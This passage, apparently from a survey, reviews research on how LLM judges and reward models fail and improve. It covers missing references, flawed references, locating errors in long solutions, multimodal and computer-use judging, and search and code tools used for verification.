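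A score that ignored the question could not reliably distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Suppose 12 pencils cost $3 and a student wants 20, so the correct price is $5. A solution that mistakenly uses 15 pencils for $3 will reach $4 with no other errors. The same solution would be correct if the question had offered 15 pencils for $3, and a score computed from the solution alone must be the same for both questions.

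However, the experiment does not show that these reward models ignore the question. A typical solution repeats the numbers in the question, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. Even a judge that recalculated every line would barely change its score after the deletion. Many wrong solutions also contradict themselves, which makes consistency a useful guide for choosing among answers to one question.

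The results of the other changes are even evidence against the claim in the paper's title. Random numbers in the question make almost every correct solution wrong, so a perfect reward model should change its scores sharply. Xu, Dong and colleagues measured only the size of the change, so we can't tell whether the scores fell as they should. When the question is replaced with a different one, all the candidates are wrong. A perfect reward model would have no reason to prefer any of them, so selection should do about as well as no selection, which is roughly what happened in three of the four rows. The models seem to detect a mismatch when they have a question to compare with the solution. Most likely, they select mostly by a learned shortcut, internal consistency, but also compare the solution with the question to some extent.

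### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. Three annotators marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14 percent of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew whether each judge had answered a question correctly itself.

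The table gives agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, on choosing the correct answer from a pair in which exactly one was correct. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
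| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Ignoring ties, a kappa of 0.30 means that GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 65 percent of the time, and 0.83 means about 92 percent. Phi 4 did no better than guessing on the questions it had got wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan et al., 2025) similarly found that GPT-4o barely beats chance on hard pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

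Questions that a judge gets wrong are also harder in general, so difficulty might explain part of the gap between the rows, but not the gap between the columns, which compare the same judge on the same questions. On the questions each had failed, the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with the expert's reference, while the larger GPT-4o reached only 0.30 without one.

The experiment doesn't show whether the judges lacked evidence or computation. One question describes a two-year telephone lease, with payments of $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after a year and $9,000 at the end, and asks how it affects the accounts for the first nine months. The accounting rule spreads the total evenly, so the expense is $21,000 / 2 × 9/12 = $7,875, although the company has paid only $3,000. A judge could get this wrong because it lacks the rule, which is a lack of evidence, or because it applies the rule to twelve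 months instead of nine, which is a failure of computation. The expert's reference gives both the method and the result, so it would correct either error.

The column with the judge's own answer hints at what extra computation can do without new evidence, because the judge writes an answer before grading. This helped only on questions the judge could answer. On the questions it failed, GPT-4o graded against its own wrong answers, and agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though the error margins overlap.

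### When the reference is the problem

References help a judge only if they are correct, and developers often let a model write them. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. They also tested deliberately bad references on the questions GPT-4o could answer. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with one written by an expert. It fell to 0.21 when experts edited the references to contain a mistake, but references taken from unrelated questions did no harm (0.50). Correct answers written by GPT-4o and verified by experts did nearly as well as the expert-written ones (0.61), so a reference's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it.

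When Lee and colleagues gave judges altered reference answers, the judges often ignored them and relied on their own beliefs. They ignored absurd replacements more often than plausible ones. On the science questions, random replacements roughly halved GPT-4o's accuracy, while plausible wrong ones left it at 77.1 percent. In most of the mistakes, the judge rejected an answer that matched the new reference. Swapping in a famous person caused more errors than swapping in an obscure one, perhaps because the judge had stronger beliefs about the famous person.

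In both experiments, judges tend to follow a plausible wrong reference and disregard an absurd one, but the experiments score this behavior by opposite standards. Lee and colleagues counted disregarding the reference as an error. Krumdick and colleagues compared verdicts with the truth, so following a bad reference counted against the judge, and they describe cases where a judge noticed the mistake and rightly overruled it. Neither following the reference nor overruling it is safe in general. When a reference contradicts what the judge learned in training, the reference may be wrong or the judge's knowledge may be out of date, and a static judge has no third source to check. The failure Lee and colleagues found is a learned habit, but a judge can also lack the evidence to decide when to trust the reference.

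A reference can also be correct but incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied graders that compare an answer with a list of accepted answers. These lists omit correct alternatives and become outdated. The researchers had annotators look up the facts for answers in EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five question-answering systems. They estimated that about 30 percent of the answers labeled wrong in the collection are correct, and about 4 percent of those labeled right are wrong.

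Judges that saw only the list inherited these gaps. On 26 correct answers that the collection had marked wrong, their scores averaged between 0.29 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges that received retrieved facts averaged between 0.65 and 0.78. The judges were current models, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoned before it answered, so the problem is missing evidence, which a newer model doesn't fix.

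The static judge's main fault here was rejecting good answers. On 384 newly labeled answers, the best judge with only the list gave wrong answers a mean score of 0.027 but took an average of 0.198 off the score of correct ones. Feng and colleagues' grader, which consults retrieved facts when the list does not settle the matter, reduced the average penalty on correct answers to 0.082 but raised the mean score of wrong ones to 0.073. That makes it a worse choice if false acceptances are the main worry. The new grader also fills in a structured form, so retrieval may not account for all of the difference.

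### One early mistake in a long solution

Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3. A solution finds 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, adds them to get 83, and concludes that 17 numbers remain. The arithmetic is correct, but the sum counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, and the right answer is 33. A judge that has accepted the 83 will find nothing wrong with the 17. If the solution then includes the correct observation that two of every six consecutive numbers are divisible by neither, which would make about 33, that may be the first step the judge rejects, because it is the only one that contradicts what came before.

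Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, formalize the difference between where an error enters a solution and where it shows. A judge that reads forward checks whether the question and the earlier steps support each step. They add a second test, which checks whether each step is a valid basis for the next. They prove that two solutions can get the same forward results at every step and still differ in where the inconsistency first becomes detectable, so no rule that uses only forward results can find that place in every solution. Their method uses both tests, then works back from where the inconsistency shows to the earlier step that best explains it. They report consistent gains over other ways of verifying the steps. The method uses no outside information, which suggests that the forward judge fails because it doesn't do the right computation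 rather than because it lacks information, at least when the mistake is logical.

The usual test for this skill is ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes it as a set of model-written solutions to mathematics problems from four sources of increasing difficulty, each solution labeled with its first wrong step or as fully correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives the score as the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. If a judge approves 95 percent of the correct solutions and finds the first error in 40 percent of the faulty ones, it scores about 56 percent, compared with a simple average of 67.5. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the benchmark's finding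 that several process reward models generalized poorly to harder problems.

Current models do better, but they too lose accuracy when they have to find the first error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 synthetic solutions of seven to ten steps. The strongest, Gemini-3.1, classified steps as valid or invalid with an accuracy of 0.941 but found the first invalid step with an accuracy of only 0.825. The paper concludes that finding the first error is a different ability from classifying steps. But most of the gap could arise because a judge has to classify every step correctly up to and including the first error. If mistakes on different steps are independent, the chance of doing so is 0.941³, or 0.83, when the error is in the third step, and 0.78 when it is in the fourth.

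By the same arithmetic, a judge with an accuracy of 0.941 per step would correctly locate an error in step 40 only 9 percent of the time. Even at 0.99 per step, it would succeed only 67 percent of the time. These figures are rough because real mistakes are not independent, but they show why a judge that seems dependable on a short proof can fail on a long one.

Some errors also leave little visible evidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in reasoning about images and tested whether six models could detect them. Omitted steps were the hardest errors to detect for all six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

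### What judges that reason still miss

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, and a judge trained to reason catches many of these errors. Reasoning models followed the altered references of Lee and colleagues far better than ordinary models did. ThinkPRM, a process reward model that writes out its check of each step, needed far fewer labeled steps in training than conventional process reward models. Training on labeled steps also helps. In the ProcessBench comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the best model was the one with additional large-scale supervision of this kind. As judges improve, they can also answer more questions themselves, but the policies they grade improve too, and developers give those policies harder questions.

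A judge can reason at length without checking the reasoning it is given. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three judges that reason before giving a verdict: DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They made four altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. In the first copy, they changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning. In the second, they removed the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the final answer. The third had a wrong final answer after sound reasoning. In the fourth, they replaced the correct result with the same wrong number wherever it appeared, so that the reasoning seemed to support the wrong answer. Each judge gave three verdicts per copy, and the majority verdict counted.

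The judges accepted 93, 98 and 90 percent of the untouched solutions. When a number in the middle of the solution was changed, they accepted 93, 98 and 92 percent. Deleting a quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The two larger judges accepted far fewer solutions when only the final answer was wrong, but they accepted the wrong answer more often when the reasoning agreed with it. The smaller judge accepted most of the wrong answers.

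The changed number is the weaker part of this evidence. Later steps use the right values, so it looks like a typing error that a sensible reader might forgive. The comparison between the two kinds of wrong answer is stronger evidence. A judge that had solved the problem itself would reject both copies equally, because both end in the same kind of mistake. If it accepts the consistent copy more often, it is rewarding agreement between the steps and the answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) inferred much the same shortcut from a less direct test on smaller models. Taşaltı and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2026) in which frontier judges rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

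The shortcut affects published results. CoT-Pass@k, the metric under test, counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning, so it should be lower than a metric based on answers alone when models often guess correctly. The average difference was 19.7 points for models of the Qwen2.5 generation and 4.1 points for current ones. Newer models may reason better when they get the right answer, but a judge that bases its verdict mostly on the answer would also produce a small difference.

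Better reasoning also can't make up for evidence that the judge never receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) isolated this cause by giving the same judge the same answer with and without its source. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the retrieved passages did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. With the passages, it flagged the answer at once and pointed out that the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge can easily flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests judges on deliberately incomplete records, scores their findings by the reasons they give.

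Kumar and colleagues ran three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 on a collection of claims labeled against source documents. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faulty and on sound claims, where 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Showing a judge the source made a difference of about 0.2, while paying for a stronger judge made a difference of about 0.02. This comparison is more useful than the finding that the source helps, which is true almost by definition because a judge can't see a conflict with a hidden document. The researchers, who work for a company called Hosho, also report that only 32 of the 81 specific predictions they recorded in advance and tested met the bar they had set.

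A reference answer was not a reliable substitute for the source. It helped on questions with a single right answer, but news articles have many acceptable summaries. A judge given a correct reference summary without the article scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge given neither. Giving the judge the reference summary along with the article removed 82 percent of the precision gained from the article. A plausible document on the wrong subject also raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. But with only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, the judge found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the full source.

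## Where static judgment fails on images, documents and records of computer use

A judge of multimodal work usually has the source in its context, whether that is a photograph, a long PDF or the screenshots from an agent's run. Having the source helped the text judges of Kumar and colleagues a great deal. Multimodal judges do well on ordinary cases but make many errors on harder ones, and most of these errors seem to come from misreading evidence they already have.

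### Why a judge can have a picture and not read it

A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, cuts an image into patches and turns them into tokens, the units it also uses for text. The number of tokens is limited, so the software often shrinks large images first. If the software reduces a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,280, digits that were 12 pixels high become 4 pixels high, and a 3 may look like an 8. The model is then missing evidence, although a person could read the digit in the original file. If the digit is still legible after shrinking and the model overlooks it, the failure is missing computation.

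In a long document, the decisive detail may be on a single page. *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge that can retrieve pages and enlarge images. In one of the paper's examples, a model without tools chooses the wrong zip code for a complaint form because it relies on a Las Vegas address instead of the correct one in Carson City.

A fluent written answer can be convincing even when the judge hasn't checked it against the source. For example, if an answer about a photograph of a bathroom mentions a mirror above the sink, it sounds right because most bathrooms have one. If this bathroom has no mirror, the judge has to look at the photograph to find that out.

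### VL-RewardBench

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this skill. It contains 1,250 pairs of answers, each pair about one image, and people verified which answer in each pair is better. To find difficult pairs, the researchers had four small models judge candidates from existing preference collections and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong for human checks. This left 749 pairs about hallucination (claims about things the image does not show) and 183 about general requests. The other 318 pairs test reasoning about mathematics and exam questions with images. For these, commercial models wrote the answers, GPT-4o proposed which was better, and people checked its proposals.

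The researchers also labeled 895 pairs by type of error. In 59 percent, the error concerned whether an object was in the image. Another 21 percent involved recognition errors, such as misreading text or misidentifying a scene. Counting errors accounted for about 7 percent, and wrong attributes, such as color, for about 8 percent.

Guessing would score 50 percent. Averaged over the three parts, GPT-4o scored 62.4 percent and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 33.9 percent. Qwen2-VL-7B scored so far below chance because it was one of the four models whose mistakes determined which pairs were kept. On pairs drawn at random from the same kinds of task, Gemini models scored above 95 percent. The benchmark therefore shows which answers judges get wrong, but not how often such answers come up in ordinary use.

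Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that perception limits judges more than reasoning does. GPT-4o mini misjudged 67.9 percent of the pairs about whether an object exists, while the average error rate on the reasoning pairs was 41.8 percent. But the researchers selected perception pairs that small models had gotten wrong, and did not select the reasoning pairs this way. This selection would make perception look worse even if judges were equally good at both.

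Repeated votes helped the stronger judge and hurt some weaker ones. GPT-4o's average rose from 60.3 to 62.7 percent when it voted seven times instead of once, but Qwen2-VL-72B, which is wrong more often than right, lost 1.7 points with five votes.

Newer judges score higher. *MSRL* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, and R1-Reward, a model trained to judge. *Learning What Matters* (2026) introduces VL-MDR, another trained reward model. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) leave Qwen3-VL-32B unchanged and train a single linear layer on its internal states to prefer an image's caption to a copy with an error, such as a red fence described as blue. The table gives accuracy in percent.

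| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 52.0 | 64.2 | 51.7 |
| R1-Reward, 7B | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| VL-MDR, 7B | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| Linear layer on Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.5 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 |

*Rationale Matters* (2026) reports the highest recent score, 75.2 percent over all pairs, for a model that learns to write its own grading criteria. That model scores 93.1 percent on the hallucination pairs. The gains since GPT-4o are in hallucination and general requests. None of the newer models in the table matches GPT-4o on reasoning, although GPT-4o may have had an advantage there because it proposed the labels. Some of the progress on hallucination may come from training on the same or similar pairs, since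 they come from public collections that developers use to train reward models.

A reward model that scores higher on VL-RewardBench isn't always more useful. Li, Wei and colleagues found that six judges' scores correlated almost perfectly with how much each judge improved best-of-8 selection on exam questions. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relation among their own models. When they retrained their layer on the policy's own good and bad outputs, its choices reduced the share of captions that mention absent objects by 5.1 percentage points. That layer scored 61.5 percent on VL-RewardBench. Two layers trained on altered captions scored higher, at 66.9 and 68.2 percent, but produced no such reduction.

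### Shortcuts that bypass the picture

A reward model can also score well without using the image. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs on six subjects, and the best judges of the time scored 72 percent. With the method of Li, Fan and colleagues, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 99.8 percent on the safety pairs, while one with 8 billion scored 18.7 percent. The two models had learned opposite preferences about answer length, which almost entirely determined the score on these pairs.

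Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how well such text-only shortcuts work in *The Devil Is in the Details*. They trained one reward model on each of three collections of preferences about images, then tested every model on new pairs from all three. On pairs from the collection a model had trained on, accuracy averaged 91.4 percent. Removing the images from the test lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points, and models trained and tested without images scored only 1.2 points lower. On pairs from the other two collections, accuracy averaged 68.1 percent even with the images.

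A reward model can learn to judge the answer pairs in the POVID collection without seeing the images. Its makers created the bad answers by inserting false details into good ones. These details were often irrelevant to the question, so a reward model could learn to reject irrelevant description. The model trained on POVID scored 98.8 percent on new POVID pairs without their images, but in one test on another collection it scored 47.8 percent, which is worse than guessing.

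High accuracy without images proves only that the text is usually enough to pick the right answer. To test whether reward models still rely on the text when they have the image, the researchers trained a text-only version of each model and divided the unfamiliar pairs by whether that version judged them correctly. The models with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only version got wrong than on the pairs it got right. Some of this gap must reflect difficulty, because a pair can be hard for both models for reasons unrelated to reliance on the text.

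Their remedy gives better evidence that the shortcut matters. It multiplies the training loss for each pair by

weight = L_text / (L + L_text)

where L is the reward model's loss on the pair and L_text is the twin's. If the twin's loss is 0.1 and the reward model's is 0.3, the weight is 0.25. If the twin's loss is 1.5 and the reward model's is 0.5, it is 0.75, so training concentrates on pairs that the text alone does not settle. Accuracy on unfamiliar collections rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, at a cost of 1.2 points on familiar ones. The images and labels were the same as before, so the original models had failed to use evidence they already had.

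The shortcut can make selecting answers with a reward model worse than not selecting at all. InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection on a general test of visual question answering. When a reward model trained on one of the collections chose among 64 answers, the score fell to 39.9. With the remedy, it rose to 44.5.

### Computer-use runs that claim success

Records of computer use combine these difficulties. A run can include a hundred screenshots, along with the agent's own account of what it did. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested how well 27 vision-language models judge such records. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carried out tasks on the web, Ubuntu, Windows and an emulated Android phone. Three annotators independently decided whether each run had succeeded. They agreed on 75 percent of 1,128 runs, and senior reviewers resolved or discarded the rest.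 Of the 1,019 runs that remained, 440 were successes.

Each judge received the task, the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots, but had no tools. The researchers also assembled a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and chose them so that about 70 percent were failures. The table shows results for six of the judges, in percent.

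| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accuracy, hard set | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures accepted, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 11.1 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 12.2 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 7.8 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 22.7 |
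| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 53.7 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 98.5 |

The best judges score close to 90 percent on the full set, a level the researchers describe as a common working standard for training. On the hard set, no judge reaches 70 percent and the mean is 52. A judge that rejected every hard run would score as well as Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 can partly distinguish successes from failures, accepting 70 percent of the successes and only 30 percent of the failures. But failures are so common in the hard set that they make up about half of the runs it accepts.

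Most judges err by accepting too many failed runs. Across all 27 judges, false acceptances outnumber false rejections three to one, and two-thirds of all errors come from accepting tasks that the agent left incomplete. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every failure in the hard set. In one failed run, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the visible source data were nonzero. The bias is much weaker in the best judges. Opus 4.8 accepts 11 percent of failed runs and rejects 9 percent of successful ones, and GPT-5.2 is too strict.

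Judges are even worse at grading how well a successful run went. The best judge scored 58.7 percent at rating whether the agent had done anything beyond its task. A judge that gave every run the same rating would score 50 percent.

### The agent's account and the screen

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested what the verdicts depend on by changing one part of the input at a time and comparing the results with the original verdicts.

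| Change | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Three screenshots instead of five | Under half a point | 5–7% |
| No marker showing where the agent clicked | No loss | 5–7% |
| No thoughts, but all actions | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No thoughts or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, verdict sampled again | Little change | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots changed verdicts no more than asking the same judge twice did. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by two or three points, in no consistent direction. Removing the text had a much larger effect, especially on the web, where the text the agent typed reveals much of what it was trying to do. The researchers conclude that judges rely more on the agent's narrative than on the screen, which would explain why a confident claim of success fools them.

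The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, because the text covers the whole run while the screenshots cover only its last few moments. Even an ideal judge could therefore lose more accuracy without the text than without the screenshots, and no test removed all the screenshots. Removing the agent's thoughts also lowered judges' accuracy, which suggests that its account did not mainly mislead them. On the hard set, judges had more trouble with misread screens and misdirected clicks than with bad plans, which are visible in the text. This is better evidence that judges trust the agent too much, though weak vision could also explain it.

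Verdicts that flip in opposite directions cancel out in an evaluation's average accuracy, but in training a single flipped verdict can reward a failure or punish a success.

### More thinking and more judges

More reasoning helped weak judges more than strong ones. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.8 points in accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, which already reasoned at length, gained only 0.4. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0 percent at medium effort to 90.4 percent at the highest setting.

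Combining judges added little. The best judges tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues also report that an "oracle", which picks the correct verdict whenever at least one judge in the pool gave it, would be right on 99 percent of runs. This is weak evidence that the judges can collectively identify the correct verdict, because there are only two possible verdicts, so whenever two judges disagree, one of them must be right. If one judge accepted every run and another rejected every run, the oracle would be right 100 percent of the time.

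### Misread evidence or missing evidence

The annotators labeled the runs from the records, without inspecting the machines afterward. For most of these runs, the record was enough for a careful reader, and many of the judges' errors are failures to read the evidence. The annotators did have an advantage, because they had tried the software themselves and saw every screenshot, while the judges saw only five. Some errors on long runs may come from screenshots that the judge never received. But five judges did not become consistently more accurate when they received up to sixteen screenshots, so missing screenshots were probably not their main problem.

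Training also improved judgment without adding evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on, then trained it further on cases it found difficult, mostly failed runs that looked successful. The average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures rose from 79.4 to 86.3 percent on the full set, but only from 55.9 to 61.9 percent on the hard set. There, the model rejected 58 percent of failures, up from 14 percent, but accepted 66 percent of successes, down from 98 percent. Much of the change came from rejecting more runs of both kinds rather than from telling them apart better.

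OSReward cannot measure how often the record is insufficient. If a setting failed to save and no screenshot showed it, the annotators could have made the same mistake as the judges. Benchmarks that label runs with a program that inspects the machine can catch such cases. On desktop tasks from existing benchmarks, even the best judges disagreed with these programs on roughly a quarter of verdicts, while they disagreed with OSReward's human labels on about a tenth. On one of these benchmarks, OSWorld, 88 percent of the judges' errors were false acceptances, and accuracy fell from 76 to 57 percent on runs longer than 16 steps. Sun, Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall to the fact that the last five screenshots can't confirm that a long task is complete. Missing evidence may well explain part of the higher disagreement with the programs, but the tasks also differ and the programs make mistakes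 too. A judge that can probe the live software could settle some of these disagreements.

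## How a reward model checks text: search, code and step-by-step verification

A judge checks text mainly with two tools. A search engine supplies facts that the judge doesn't know, and a Python interpreter does computations that language models often get wrong, such as counting words. The harder part is deciding which checks to run, turning their results into a verdict, and training a model to do both.

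Themis (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) was an early reward model with tools. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes Themis's checks as simple ones on short answers, such as looking up a date in a calendar. Themis learned by imitating worked examples, and the answers in its training data averaged 49 tokens, or a few sentences. Later systems check much longer answers, and several learn by trial and error which checks lead to correct verdicts.

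### Fixed checks and a formula

RewardAgent, which Peng and colleagues describe in the 2025 paper *Agentic Reward Modeling*, adds verification scores to the score of a conventional reward model. A language model called the router reads the user's instruction and decides whether the answers need a check of their facts, a check of explicit constraints such as length, or both. The final score of answer y to instruction x is

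r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y), summed over the checks i that the router picked

Here r_RM is the score from ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preferences, and a_i is the score from check i. The weights λ and w_i determine how much each part counts, and Peng and colleagues set them all to 1.

Suppose a user asks for the height of Mount Everest in one sentence of at most 15 words. Answer A is a polished sentence of 30 words that gives 8,611 meters, which is the height of K2. Answer B is a plain sentence of seven words that gives 8,849 meters. The router picks both checks. The factual check gathers evidence about the height, on which the answers disagree, and scores both. The constraint check writes one script that counts sentences and another that counts words, runs them on each answer and averages the results. If a script crashes, the model receives the error message and rewrites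 it. With invented scores, the totals are:

| Answer | Preference score | Facts | Constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |

The preference score alone would select A, but the checks reverse the result. That reversal depends on the scale of the preference score, which can differ between reward models. If another reward model scored the same answers 8 and 6, the totals would be 8.5 and 8, and the wrong answer would rank first. Peng and colleagues note that developers can replace ArmoRM with another reward model, but they may then need new weights.

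Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on three benchmarks that ask for the better of two answers. Using GPT-4o mini for the checks, it averaged 72.5 percent accuracy, compared with 56.5 for ArmoRM alone and 45.9 for GPT-4o mini as an ordinary judge. The benefit of running code is clearest on IFBench, a set of 444 pairs they built to test constraints. When they replaced the constraint check with a single score from the language model, accuracy fell from 75.5 to 60.4 percent.

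Replacing the factual check in the same way lowered accuracy on another benchmark, RM-Bench, from 73.1 to 54.0 percent. But this check uses the model's own knowledge by default, so the gain didn't come from outside evidence. Isolating the point of disagreement and recalling facts about it seem to help the model use what it already knows, so the check supplies missing computation in the sense used above.

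Adding a real search engine lowered the average from 72.5 to 70.3 percent, and accuracy on JudgeBench's knowledge questions fell from 68.2 to 60.7 percent. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained noise or irrelevant material. A version built on the weaker Llama 3 8B gained 2.3 points on the same knowledge questions with search, perhaps because it had less knowledge of its own, but it too lost accuracy on RM-Bench.

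The router was also a weak point. When the researchers ran only the check that suited each benchmark, instead of letting the router choose, the GPT-4o mini version gained two to four points. The Llama version rose from 52.9 to 73.1 percent on JudgeBench, so its factual check worked well but the system often failed to benefit from it. An unneeded constraint check can do as much harm as a missing factual one, because its score has the same weight in the sum.

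### Choosing each search from the results so far

A long answer about medicine can contain dozens of claims, and the question alone doesn't show which ones need checking. OpenReward, Hu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge, therefore chooses one search at a time. It receives a question and two answers, reasons briefly, and searches Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers or a collection of medical literature. After reading the results, it either searches again or picks the better answer. It is instructed to give up after two failed attempts. Its copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018, so the judge can't use it to check anything more recent.

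Training such a judge requires pairs of long answers with reliable labels, which are expensive to collect from experts. Hu and colleagues generated 27,000 pairs automatically. They sampled a document and had a language model write a question based on it. The model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it. They labeled the answer written with the document as the better one.

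This label records which answer had a source, not which one is correct. A judge may also be able to guess the label from the text, without searching for anything. In one of the pairs, about classifying French literature by genre, one answer begins with a disclaimer that the provided information does not discuss the subject, while the other mentions the DEFT 2014 challenge, a competition that does not appear in the question.

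The judge learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

R = R_verdict + sign(R_verdict) · λ · R_tool

where R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, R_tool is 1 for choosing a suitable tool and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A correct verdict earns 1.5 with a suitable search and 1 without one. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however well the judge searched.

Training samples five runs on each pair and favors those that score above the group's average. Suppose the five rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.8, so training reinforces all three correct runs, but it reinforces the one that didn't search only weakly. If the rewards are instead 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, the average is 1.3, and training discourages the two runs that reached the right verdict without searching. The judge therefore learns to search even when it could have reached the right verdict without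 doing so.

Hu and colleagues tested two other versions of this reward. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge stopped searching and guessed, and its accuracy dropped. When they gave credit for using suitable tools even after a wrong verdict, it searched too much, because it could earn reward without judging correctly. Doubling λ made no statistically significant difference.

They also compared OpenReward with other judges on new pairs made by the same method. RM-R1 is a judge that reasons in text without tools. The table gives accuracy in percent.

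| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4 | 58.6 | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.6 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with search | 75.6 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 63.2 |
| RM-R1, 7B | 55.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| RM-R1, trained further on the 27,000 pairs | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| OpenReward, 7B | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

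RM-R1 gained almost 14 points from the new pairs without searching, so a judge can learn part of the label from the text alone. OpenReward scored another 23 points higher. Search probably explains much of that, although the two judges also differ in their earlier training. GPT-4o's 44 percent on medicine is below chance, so it tended to prefer the answers written without a document. Unsupported answers may often mislead judges, or having the document may not always have produced the better answer.

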